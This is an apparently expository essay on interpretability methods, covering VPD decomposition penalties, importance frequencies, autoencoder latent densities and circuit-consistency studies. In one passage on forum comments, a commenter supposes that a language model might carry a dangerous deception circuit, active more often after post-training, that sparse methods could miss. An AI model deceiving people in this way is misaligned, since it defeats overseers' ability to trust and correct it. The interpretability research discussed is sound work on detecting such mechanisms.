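A subcomponent that merges several circuits can matter on far more inputs than any one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share neurons, and the sum of each group is still a rank-one matrix. If all 64 circuits were active equally often, each would matter on 1.6% of inputs, but a subcomponent that merged one group would matter on 12.5%.

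A component that merged unrelated mechanisms would need 36 independent ones, each mattering on 16% of tokens, to matter on 99.8% of tokens. Far fewer would be needed if the mechanisms divided the tokens between them. One value subcomponent in layer 1, 1.attn.v:346, is labeled as positive for function words, such as "the" and "of", and negative for content words. Together, these two groups include nearly every word. The subcomponent could be one mechanism that distinguishes two kinds of word or two mechanisms along one line, depending on what later layers do with each sign. If the same later components respond to both signs, a single mechanism is more plausible. Mechanisms that the model needs on all the same tokens are even harder to tell apart, because separating them does little to improve the training objective.

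Query 316 is used in two behaviours and writes along the same vector in both. The two keys determine whether attention goes to a recent token or a boundary. Splitting the query would produce two copies of the same vector, so its use in two behaviours is not enough to make it a merger.

A low threshold probably doesn't explain query 316's high frequency, because removing the query had a large effect on average attention. But the effect could still be small on many tokens. Removing the query at individual positions and recording the KL divergence each time would settle this. If the frequency were still above 90% at a threshold of 0.1 nats, for example, tiny scores could not explain it.

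Constant components are also hard to study by comparing texts. Bushnaq and colleagues could examine what the heads copy on tokens where key 119 is important, but the same filter is of little use for key 329 because it keeps almost every token. The few tokens it excludes may be more revealing. Key 329 is important on 99.8% of tokens, which leaves about one exception in each 512-token sequence. That exception could plausibly be the last token, since no later token can attend to it.

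Query 316 is unimportant on about 17 tokens per sequence. One of them must be the first token, which can attend only to itself. The others may come soon after it, because two other query subcomponents, 1.attn.q:149 and 1.attn.q:497, tend to be active just after the first token and could replace query 316 there. If the others were instead spread through the text, the words at those positions would be the best evidence of what can make the model stop attending to recent tokens.

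## How training for sparsity shapes the measured frequencies

VPD's training objective penalises a subcomponent more per token the more often it is important, yet query 316 and key 329 are important on almost every token. The model's computation presumably depends on them that often, because a decomposition that used them less would have had a lower penalty. A low frequency is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model rarely performs that computation, or that the objective favoured splitting a common computation into rare pieces.

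### Two penalties

For a batch of $N$ tokens, VPD's importance penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_t |g_{c,t}|^p.$$

SPD had a penalty of the same form. In VPD, the exponent $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. A score of 0.1 on every token adds a penalty of 0.01 per token at the start and 0.40 at the end, while a score of 1 on 10% of tokens adds an average of 0.1 per token throughout. Early training therefore favours slight importance on many tokens, and late training favours full importance on a few. Bushnaq and colleagues start with a high exponent because it makes training easier, and lower it because a low exponent comes closer to counting the positive scores. The low final exponent probably helps explain why most of VPD's scores act as yes-or-no labels.

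The importance penalty limits how many subcomponents are important at a token, but not how often each one is. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues considered rank-one subcomponents simple enough to need no further penalty. But a single rank-one subcomponent can contain several circuits, like those that seemed to have unrelated roles for positive and negative inputs. Splitting such a subcomponent doesn't lower the importance penalty, because at least one of the pieces is important whenever the original was. VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty:

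$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_t |g_{c,t}|^p.$$

If every score is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of tokens in the batch on which the component is important. The penalty then grows roughly as $f\log f$, where $f$ is the importance frequency. The table compares two ways of covering the same 512 tokens in a batch of 1,024.

| Decomposition | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
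|---|---|---|
| One component important on 512 tokens | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Two components important on 256 different tokens each | 0.50 | 4.00 |

The importance penalty is the same for both, but the frequency penalty is 0.50 lower for the pair. The reduction is larger for the theoretical network with 64 circuits in groups of eight. In a batch the size of VPD's, splitting every merged subcomponent into its eight circuits lowers that network's frequency penalty by 25%.

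### What one more important token costs

The main decomposition uses batches of 32,768 tokens, with a coefficient of 0.0002 on the importance penalty and 0.0001 on the frequency penalty. The table shows the combined penalty in units of 0.0002, assuming scores of 0 or 1.

| Importance frequency | Important tokens per batch | Average cost of each, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 3.5 |
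| 1% | 328 | 5.2 |
| 16% | 5,243 | 7.2 |
| 99.8% | 32,702 | 8.5 |

The sparsity penalty for each token where a subcomponent is important is almost six times as large for a subcomponent that matters on nearly every token as for one that matters once per batch. A frequent subcomponent therefore has to contribute more at a token to outweigh the penalty for a positive score there. Two subcomponents with the same effect on a prediction could receive different scores because one matters more often elsewhere in the text.

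This appears to matter in practice, judging by the losses from the last training step. The combined penalty was 1,102 units per token, or about 5.4 for each of the roughly 205 subcomponents in use. The importance penalty can account for only about 205 of those units, so the frequency penalty made up at least four fifths of the total despite its smaller coefficient. The combined penalty added 0.22 to the training loss, compared with 0.41 from the two reconstruction terms.

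The frequency penalty also depends on the batch size, because it uses the number of important tokens in the batch instead of their share. Doubling the batch adds about half a unit to the penalty for each important token, except for very rare subcomponents. This has much the same effect as raising the importance coefficient. But batch size hardly changes how much an even split reduces the penalty. For a component that matters on half of all tokens, the reduction is 0.50 with either 1,024 or 32,768 tokens.

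Batch size also determines how rarely a component must be important before splitting it no longer lowers the frequency penalty. A component that is important once in every batch has a penalty of $1\times\log_2 2 = 1$ per batch. Two components that take turns, each important once in every other batch, have the same total penalty on average. Anyone repeating the decomposition with another batch size would therefore need to adjust the coefficients before comparing frequencies.

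### The argument from description length

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by considering how precisely one would have to store each subcomponent. Rounding the numbers in a subcomponent introduces a small error $\delta$, which they assume does damage only on tokens where the subcomponent is important. If the damage on each of these tokens is about $a\,\delta^n$, keeping the total below a limit $\varepsilon$ requires

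$$s_c\,a\,\delta^n < \varepsilon.$$

Each extra bit of precision halves $\delta$, so the number of bits needed grows as $\frac{1}{n}\log_2 s_c$. With $n=2$, a subcomponent that matters four times as often needs one more bit for each of its numbers. Multiplying the number of bits by the share of tokens on which the subcomponent matters gives a total that grows as $f\log f$.

The multiplication assumes that the subcomponent is described again on every token where it matters. If it were described once for the whole text, the description length would grow only as $\log f$, which would favour merging. One subcomponent important on 512 tokens would have a description length of $\log_2 512 = 9$, while two important on 256 each would need $8+8=16$. Repeating the description makes sense if the goal is a short, self-contained explanation of each prediction, which is how Bushnaq and colleagues frame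 it. The argument also assumes that the same error does about the same damage for every subcomponent.

They write that the form of the penalty was "largely motivated by empirical iteration" and that they have no reason to believe it is the best choice. They want a short description of the computation behind a prediction. A short description of the parameters used is only a stand-in for that, and they know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. In their experience, too small a frequency coefficient produces fewer subcomponents, each with more unrelated roles. The coefficient therefore directly influences the frequencies, and the evidence for a particular value is mostly that the resulting subcomponents looked sensible.

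### Circuits that the model uses almost all the time

The penalties can separate two circuits only if the model sometimes uses one without the other. To see why, it helps to know that the same matrix can be a sum of different rank-one pieces. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

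Each piece of the first sum handles one input dimension, while each piece of the second responds to both. If a different circuit uses each dimension, the first decomposition separates the circuits and the second mixes them, although both add up to the same weights.

As an illustration, suppose the model uses each of two circuits on a share $f$ of tokens, independently of the other. A clean component matters on a share $f$. A mixed one matters whenever the model uses either circuit, on a share

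$$1-(1-f)^2 = 2f-f^2.$$

Two mixed components have a total importance penalty of $4f-2f^2$ and two clean ones have $2f$, so separating the circuits saves $2f(1-f)$.

| Share of tokens using each circuit, $f$ | Frequency of each mixed component | Total for two mixed | Total for two clean | Saving | Saving as a share of the mixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 47% |
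| 50% | 75% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 1.98 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1% |

The saving equals the share of tokens on which the model uses exactly one of the two circuits. If it always uses them together, the saving is zero, whatever $f$ is. Adding the frequency penalty at VPD's settings changes the percentages only slightly, to 51% at $f=10\%$, 10% at 90% and 1.1% at 99%.

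The percentage savings make frequent circuits look harder to separate than they may be. Gradient descent responds to the absolute saving, which under the importance penalty is 0.18 at frequencies of both 10% and 90%. The incentive to separate circuits becomes very small only close to 100%. At 99%, both penalties together save about 0.00004 per token in VPD's training loss, which a tiny difference in reconstruction could outweigh.

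If training worked well and a component stays at 99.8% throughout, it more plausibly contains one or several constant circuits than a mixture of moderately frequent ones. Ten independent circuits that the model uses on half of all tokens each could mix into ten components that each matter on 99.9%, but separating them would halve the importance penalty. Separating two circuits that the model uses on 99% of tokens each would reduce the penalty far less, so the pressure to separate them is much weaker.

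Researchers discussed this problem in 2026 in the comments on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post announcing VPD. The commenter who had guessed that a deception circuit might be useful on one token in 10,000 worried that the method relies on components affecting only a few tokens. The commenter thought that the circuits most worth understanding are probably useful on many tokens, and that a circuit behind dangerous deception would be active much more often after post-training. The commenter saw no clear solution, because transformers don't seem very sparse, but would not have been surprised if small transformers had satisfying sparse explanations.

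One of the researchers replied that the method can find components that matter on many tokens, such as the previous-token pair. The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every prompt. Otherwise, the researcher expected the problem to be much more manageable, because separating the circuits would lower the training loss unless the model always used them together. The researcher said it was unknown whether the current method could separate two frequently used circuits under realistic conditions.

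The calculation above supports the reply about what training rewards, but it assumes that both decompositions reconstruct the model equally well and that gradient descent can get from one to the other. The previous-token pair doesn't test either assumption, because its two subcomponents are in different matrices. A better test would be to train a small model with two known circuits in one matrix, vary how often its inputs require each one, and find the frequency at which VPD stops separating them.

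### Penalising frequent latents

Training can also change the frequencies of a sparse autoencoder's latents without changing the average number active per token (L0). In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent has its own learned activation threshold. Their standard penalty is proportional to L0, so one latent active on 50% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as five latents active on 10% each.

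Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density. In the simplest form that fits their description, a latent with density $f$ costs

$$f\left(1+\frac{f}{f_0}\right),$$

where $f_0$ is the density at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $f_0=10\%$, the latent active on 50% of tokens costs 3.0, and the five latents at 10% cost 1.0 together. This is a much stronger incentive than VPD's logarithm provides.

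The researchers trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated latents active on more than about 10% of tokens, without noticeably changing the distribution of the others. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders. Automatic interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent was active, stayed about the same or improved.

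The language model was the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that the penalty helps determine whether an autoencoder has frequent latents. It doesn't show which set of latents describes the model better. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the section reporting this experiment, suggested that the frequent latents might span real dense subspaces. If so, the rarer latents produced by splitting them could describe the model less well, even if interpretability scores rose. The researchers replied that this was plausible and described the penalty as a proof of concept.

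The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that when autoencoders are trained from different random seeds, their frequent latents span nearly the same subspace, but the individual latents differ. This makes the objection more serious, because the subspace seems to reflect the language model, while the densities of individual latents could partly reflect chance. The share of tokens on which the model uses the subspace as a whole may be a more stable measurement.

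### Splitting a broad feature into narrow ones

Feature splitting occurs when a wider autoencoder or transcoder replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. It can reduce L0 as well as individual densities. Suppose every token belongs to one of ten word types and one of ten topics, and all combinations are equally common. An autoencoder with 20 latents could represent each type and each topic separately, with two latents active per token and a density of 10% for each latent. An autoencoder with 100 latents could have one for each combination, such as "verb in a legal text", with only one active per token and a density of 1% for each.

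In an extreme example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty on one distribution than the best dictionary of two latents. A better score on the training objective therefore does not by itself show that the latents correspond to features the model uses.

Features that form a hierarchy are especially prone to a related problem, absorption, in which a broad latent fails to activate on some of the tokens it should cover. Suppose words for animals make up 2% of a text and words for dogs 0.5%. If a "dog" latent also encodes that a dog is an animal, the "animal" latent can stay off at those words, and its density falls to 1.5%. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why training can favour such solutions. Dictionary learning recovers features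 stably when turning one off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. "Animal" and "dog" fail this condition because turning "animal" off means "dog" must be off too.

Very narrow autoencoders can have the opposite problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how features merge more as the dictionary shrinks, which would tend to raise densities. Changing the width can therefore raise or lower a latent's density.

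Splitting can also lower the measured importance of a latent that remains active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that when several latents share one concept's direction, each carries a scaled-down version of it, so testing them one at a time gives lower scores. If removing the original latent changed a prediction by 0.03 nats, removing one of three equal parts might change it by about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, none of the three would count as important, although the prediction depends on the concept as much as before.

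But a wider dictionary does not always lead to splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained autoencoders on networks with 64 hidden neurons that solved three simple logical tasks, varying the autoencoder's width from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity coefficient of at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off as the autoencoder grew. At 0.01 it kept rising, and at 10 the features disappeared. The levelling off is informative because the tasks limited how many meaningful features there could be, but nobody knows the corresponding limit for a language model.

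### Testing VPD for splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by repeating their decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents (19,456 to 155,648). The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition was counted differently. L0 and reconstruction quality also stayed about the same, so the average importance frequency can't have changed much. But the number of alive transcoder latents rose almost in proportion to the dictionary size, from about 4,000 to about 32,000. With 16 latents active per token, their average density would fall from 0.4% to 0.05%.

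This is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't lead VPD to split subcomponents. However, even the smallest decomposition had almost three times as many subcomponents as it used, so the test doesn't show what happens when subcomponents are scarce. The average could also stay the same while the frequencies of individual subcomponents changed.

Bushnaq and colleagues also checked how often one component in a small decomposition had several close matches in a larger one, counting writing vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. This was true of 57.0% of latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder but only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the closest writing vectors in VPD runs that differ only in their random seed have an average similarity of 0.48, so many subcomponents may have no match at all, let alone two.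 They report similar results for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, but the flat number of alive subcomponents is more convincing.

### A lookup table with perfect scores

The frequency penalty rewards splitting, so something else in VPD has to limit how far components split. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical decomposition that is deliberately useless. It has one component for each training text, with weights that reproduce the original model's output on that text. Each of these components has an importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on all others. One further component, whose importance is always 0, makes the sum equal the original weights.

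This decomposition reproduces every training output perfectly with a single component per text when all the unimportant components are removed at once. For a million texts of equal length, each component would have an importance frequency of one in a million. But one could construct these components without looking inside the original model, and they would not help on a new text. A decomposition can therefore have a low L0, low frequencies and perfect reconstruction without revealing anything about how the model works.

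VPD's criterion rules out the lookup table, because leaving another text's component switched on would normally change the output. It also limits less extreme splitting. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional input, and a decomposition replaces its two subcomponents with 100 specialised ones, each copying inputs along its own direction. If the directions are evenly spaced and the masks leave all 100 switched on but remove the remainder, the output is 50 times its correct length.

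This protection depends on how well the search finds harmful masks. The finished decomposition withstands only a short search, so some subcomponents could still be narrower than the mechanisms they represent.

The masks also permit some splits. If commas and newlines activated a key subcomponent along perpendicular directions, two subcomponents with the same writing vector could replace it, one for each kind of token. Each would have zero activation on the other's tokens, so removing it there would do no harm, and the frequency penalty would fall. Key 119 responds to both kinds of token but remained a single subcomponent, with a measured frequency of 16%. Either the model represents these tokens partly along a shared direction, in which case the 16% reflects a real general signal for boundaries, or training didn't find the lower-penalty split. One could distinguish these explanations by splitting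 key 119 by hand, continuing the training and checking whether the pieces merge again.

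## How the choice of text changes the frequency

Key 119's importance frequency of 16% is an average over every kind of text in the sample. The key responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines, so it probably matters more often in program code than in a novel. A sample with more code would then give a higher figure for the same model. If text of kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the tokens, and the component matters on a share $F_k$ of those tokens, its overall frequency is

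$$F = \sum_k w_k F_k.$$

Suppose a component matters on 80% of code tokens and 0.1% of prose tokens. If code makes up 5% of the text, the frequency is $0.05\times80\% + 0.95\times0.1\% \approx 4.1\%$. If code makes up 60%, the frequency is about 48%. The choice of text can also change which of two components looks more important. A second component that matters on 10% of both code and prose tokens has a higher frequency than the first if code makes up less than about 12% of the text, and a lower frequency if it makes up more.

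A frequency near 100% leaves less room for such differences. Key 329 is unimportant on only 0.2% of tokens. Even if all of these were in code, and code made up 5% of the text, the key would still matter on 96% of code tokens. Query 316 matters on 96.7% of tokens overall, so by the same calculation it could matter on as few as 34% of code tokens. Key 119, at 16% overall, could matter on all code tokens or none. If a kind of text made up only 0.1% of the sample, even key 329 could be unimportant on all of it.

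If a paper reports the frequency separately for each kind of text, readers can calculate it for any other mixture of those kinds. This works only if each kind is fairly uniform, and "code", for example, is itself a mixture of programming languages, comments and data.

Training a new decomposition on a different mixture of text can also change the scores themselves. In VPD, a component's penalty for each important token is about 6.2 units at a frequency of 4.1% and 8.0 units at 48%. A component with a weak effect on a code token might therefore receive a positive score if the training text contained little code, and a score of 0 if it contained a lot.

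### Position and context length

The importance of some components depends on where a token is in the sequence. Bushnaq and colleagues found three attention-key subcomponents in layer 1 (1.attn.k:121, 1.attn.k:315 and 1.attn.k:357) that tend to be important only on the first few tokens. Those tokens make up a smaller share of the text when the sequences are longer, so the measured frequency of these subcomponents should depend on sequence length.

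Other components become more frequent in longer sequences. For example, a query that matches a particular word can matter only after that word has occurred. The table compares two invented components. One matters on the first four tokens of every sequence. The other matters on every token after the first occurrence of a certain word, which occurs at random on 1% of tokens.

| Sequence length | Matters on the first four tokens | Matters after a certain word |
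|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.3% | 26% |
| 512 | 0.8% | 81% |
| 4,096 | 0.1% | 98% |

The second component would seem occasional in short messages and nearly constant in long documents, even though it follows the same rule in both. The 67-million-parameter model has a limit of 512 tokens, so it can't be tested on longer contexts.

### Different examples of the same task

Dividing text into kinds is most useful if a component behaves consistently within each kind. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this consistency on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, finding an object's colour in a short passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

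For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much patching each unit with its value from an altered prompt would change the probability of the right answer. The top 10% of units formed the circuit for that example, and the task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. This is similar to applying a 50% cutoff to an importance frequency, except that it counts examples instead of tokens and selects units by rank instead of effect size.

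Li and Subramani measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's units to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. They compared the accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

| Units and method of estimation | Median consistency | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
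|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Whole heads and blocks recur across examples, but mostly because they matter for every task. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur in most of that task's examples. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they repeated the test with mean ablation.

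Heads and blocks are consistent partly because of the method. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit contains 24 units, and under integrated gradients nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 such blocks, so the circuits have to overlap heavily whatever the task.

Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. They added each autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that the model's output stayed the same until they removed a latent. The latents' average consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for heads and blocks. By task, the latents' consistency was 41% for addition, 29% for colours and 22% for names, but only 2% to 5% for the other three. With a 75% cutoff instead of 50%, no task exceeded 8.4%.

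The latents were about as specific as neurons. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did, by an average of 28.3% of the original accuracy. Narrower latents probably don't explain the low consistency, because autoencoders with four times as many latents gave similar results on the three tasks tested.

The task with names shows why a high frequency can be misleading. Removing the 256 latents that appeared in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of latents for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the second test removed many more latents, about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. Still,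 the most frequent latents were clearly not the ones the answer depended on most.

Even a single task's frequency can therefore average over examples where a component is essential and examples where it does nothing. The selection method somewhat exaggerates this variation, because a latent whose own effect stays the same can drop out of an example's top 10% when others have larger effects. Like other patching methods, it can also miss latents that have the same value on both prompts.

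The VPD subcomponents kept for a prediction also vary between similar prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues kept 150 subcomponents for predicting "her" after "The princess lost". They kept 160 for the prompt "The prince lost", and 95 were in both sets at the same positions. They used a weaker penalty for the prince prompt, so the different nouns may not account for all of the variation.

### Further training on the same or different text

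Companies usually train a language model further before releasing it as a chat assistant. If a component's frequency is 4.1% for the original model on web text and 13.6% for the assistant on conversations, both the text and the model have changed. With a prime for the values after training, the difference is

$$F' - F = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,F_k + \sum_k w'_k\,(F'_k - F_k).$$

The first sum is the effect of the new mixture, and the second is the effect of changes in the model. Suppose conversations contain 20% code instead of 5%, and training changes the component's rate from 80% to 60% in code and from 0.1% to 2% in prose. Running the original model on the conversations would give a frequency of 16.1%. The new mixture therefore adds 12.0 percentage points, and the changes in the model subtract 2.5. Without this run, a researcher might conclude that further training had made the component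 more important overall.

In one comparison, Li and Subramani kept the tasks the same and changed only the model. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The table shows roughly how many neurons appeared in at least half of the example circuits, estimated with integrated gradients. Each example's circuit contains 10% of the model's neurons in both versions, so a change in these numbers means the neurons' frequencies have changed.

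| Task | Llama, original | Llama, tuned | Gemma, original | Gemma, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 916 | 895 | 851 | 1,094 |
| True or false | 2,734 | 764 | 2,862 | 1,996 |
| Names | 1,553 | 2,180 | 1,824 | 2,156 |
| Colours | 6,767 | 5,972 | 6,874 | 5,392 |
| Easy science | 384 | 284 | 460 | 475 |
| Hard science | 200 | 160 | 173 | 199 |

The number fell in both models for true-or-false expressions and colours, and rose in both for names, so further training can make neurons recur more often on one task and less often on another. The largest change, Llama's on true-or-false expressions, is the hardest to interpret because both versions of the model did poorly on that task (72% and 66% correct) and removing the circuits for it had little effect. The numbers also don't show whether the same neurons recur before and after tuning.

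Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its initial training on about 4 trillion tokens, testing only heads and MLP blocks. They measured the share of each example's circuit made up of units that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Within the first 32 billion tokens, this share was 44% to 67%, depending on the task, but it was no more than 26% for most of the rest of the main stage. Two separate final stages, each with about 51 billion tokens of selected data, then raised it to 30% or more for colours and lowered it to 7% for names. A final stage with little more than 1% of the training tokens thus changed how consistently the same units appeared in the model's circuits.

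These experiments estimate causal effects on short task prompts, but they don't compare the same features on pretraining text and on conversations. Comparing activation densities would be easier but wouldn't measure causal effects.

With VPD, a researcher would first have to identify the same subcomponent in the model before and after further training. The original subcomponents would no longer add up to the new weights, and the difference would go into the remainder matrix. VPD always treats that matrix as removable, so the old decomposition would miss whatever the training had added. A new decomposition could include it, but its subcomponents might differ from the old ones by chance, as they do when only the random seed changes. Repeating both decompositions with several seeds would show how much of the difference to attribute to training.

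### How much of the model an input needs

The number of components that matter at a token can also vary with the text. The components' importance frequencies add up to the average of this number, so if the average is higher on one text than on another, at least one component must matter more often on that text.

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a model's computation is necessary for a prediction. They tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, averaging 20 words each. They divided each model's computation into connections, such as what one attention head moves from one token to another or what one MLP adds at one token. Working backwards from the prediction, they kept the connections that carried the largest vectors and set the rest to zero.

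They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the earlier example, where the probabilities changed from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3. They repeated the measurement with 15 thresholds for vector size, plotted the error against the share of connections kept, and called the area under the curve the computation density. If the error fell in a straight line from 1 with no connections kept to 0 with all of them kept, the density would be 0.5.

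On average, the error fell roughly in a straight line, and most densities were near the middle of the range. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, keeping about 30% of the connections was enough to preserve the most likely token but not the rest of the distribution. Density varied considerably between inputs. It was 0.8 for a fragment that ended with "Then" at the start of a new sentence, where many continuations are possible.

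Different models tended to have high densities on the same fragments, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. This suggests that density depends partly on the text. In a second experiment, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters continued 660 prompts, and density was higher when they produced rarer words. Density fell as the text got longer in three of the models and changed little in the other two.

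The first words after the prompt also had relatively high densities in all five models. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that human writing may require more computation because it is less familiar to a model than its own output. If so, the average number of important components in a conversation would depend on how much of it the user wrote.

VPD's average of 205 important subcomponents per token may therefore not apply to other kinds of text. However, computation density doesn't show which components cause a difference. A high-density input might need extra components or the usual ones at more tokens.

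The density values also depend on how well a vector's size predicts its importance. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better selection method could lower their estimates, and that replacing connections with their averages instead of zero could make the estimates more accurate. Some of the variation between inputs could also come from the method, if size predicts importance better on some texts than on others.

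### Decomposing a model on selected text

Someone who cares about one kind of text could measure frequencies on that text alone. The simplest way is to keep an existing decomposition and count how often its subcomponents score as important there. Another is to keep the subcomponents but learn new importances for one behaviour, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for the pronoun and bracket predictions. They suggest combining explanations of single predictions to explain the model's behaviour on narrow kinds of text, and then gradually the whole model.

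Training the whole decomposition on the selected text would be a more thorough change and would make rare components much easier to find. Suppose a component matters on one token in 10,000 overall, but only in medical text, which makes up 1% of the total. It then matters on 1% of medical tokens, so a training batch of 32,768 medical tokens would contain about 328 relevant tokens, compared with about three in a batch of general text. The decomposition could also use fewer subcomponents, because it wouldn't have to represent mechanisms that the model uses only on other text.

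But the narrower text could make some circuits impossible to separate. If the model always uses two circuits together on medical text but only one of them on legal text, training on medical text alone does not push VPD to separate them. VPD could then learn a single high-frequency component for both circuits.

Training on selected text doesn't test what the components do on other text. A component that can always be removed on medical text may be essential for code, and anything the model uses only outside medical text can end up in the remainder.

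Separate decompositions for different kinds of text would also be hard to combine. Each one, including its remainder, adds up to the model's full weights, so adding two would count every weight twice. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument for combining explanations applies to different selections from one shared set of components.

Including more of the rare text while keeping the rest would avoid some of these problems. If medical text made up half of each batch, the component in the example would matter on about 164 tokens per batch, and the other half would still help separate circuits and test removals. Researchers could weight the rates for each kind of text by its normal share to recover the overall frequency of 0.01%. However, the frequency penalty during training would depend on the unusual mixture. The component's average penalty per token where it is important would rise from about 2.0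 to 4.7 units, so VPD might score it as unimportant on some medical tokens where it has a small effect.
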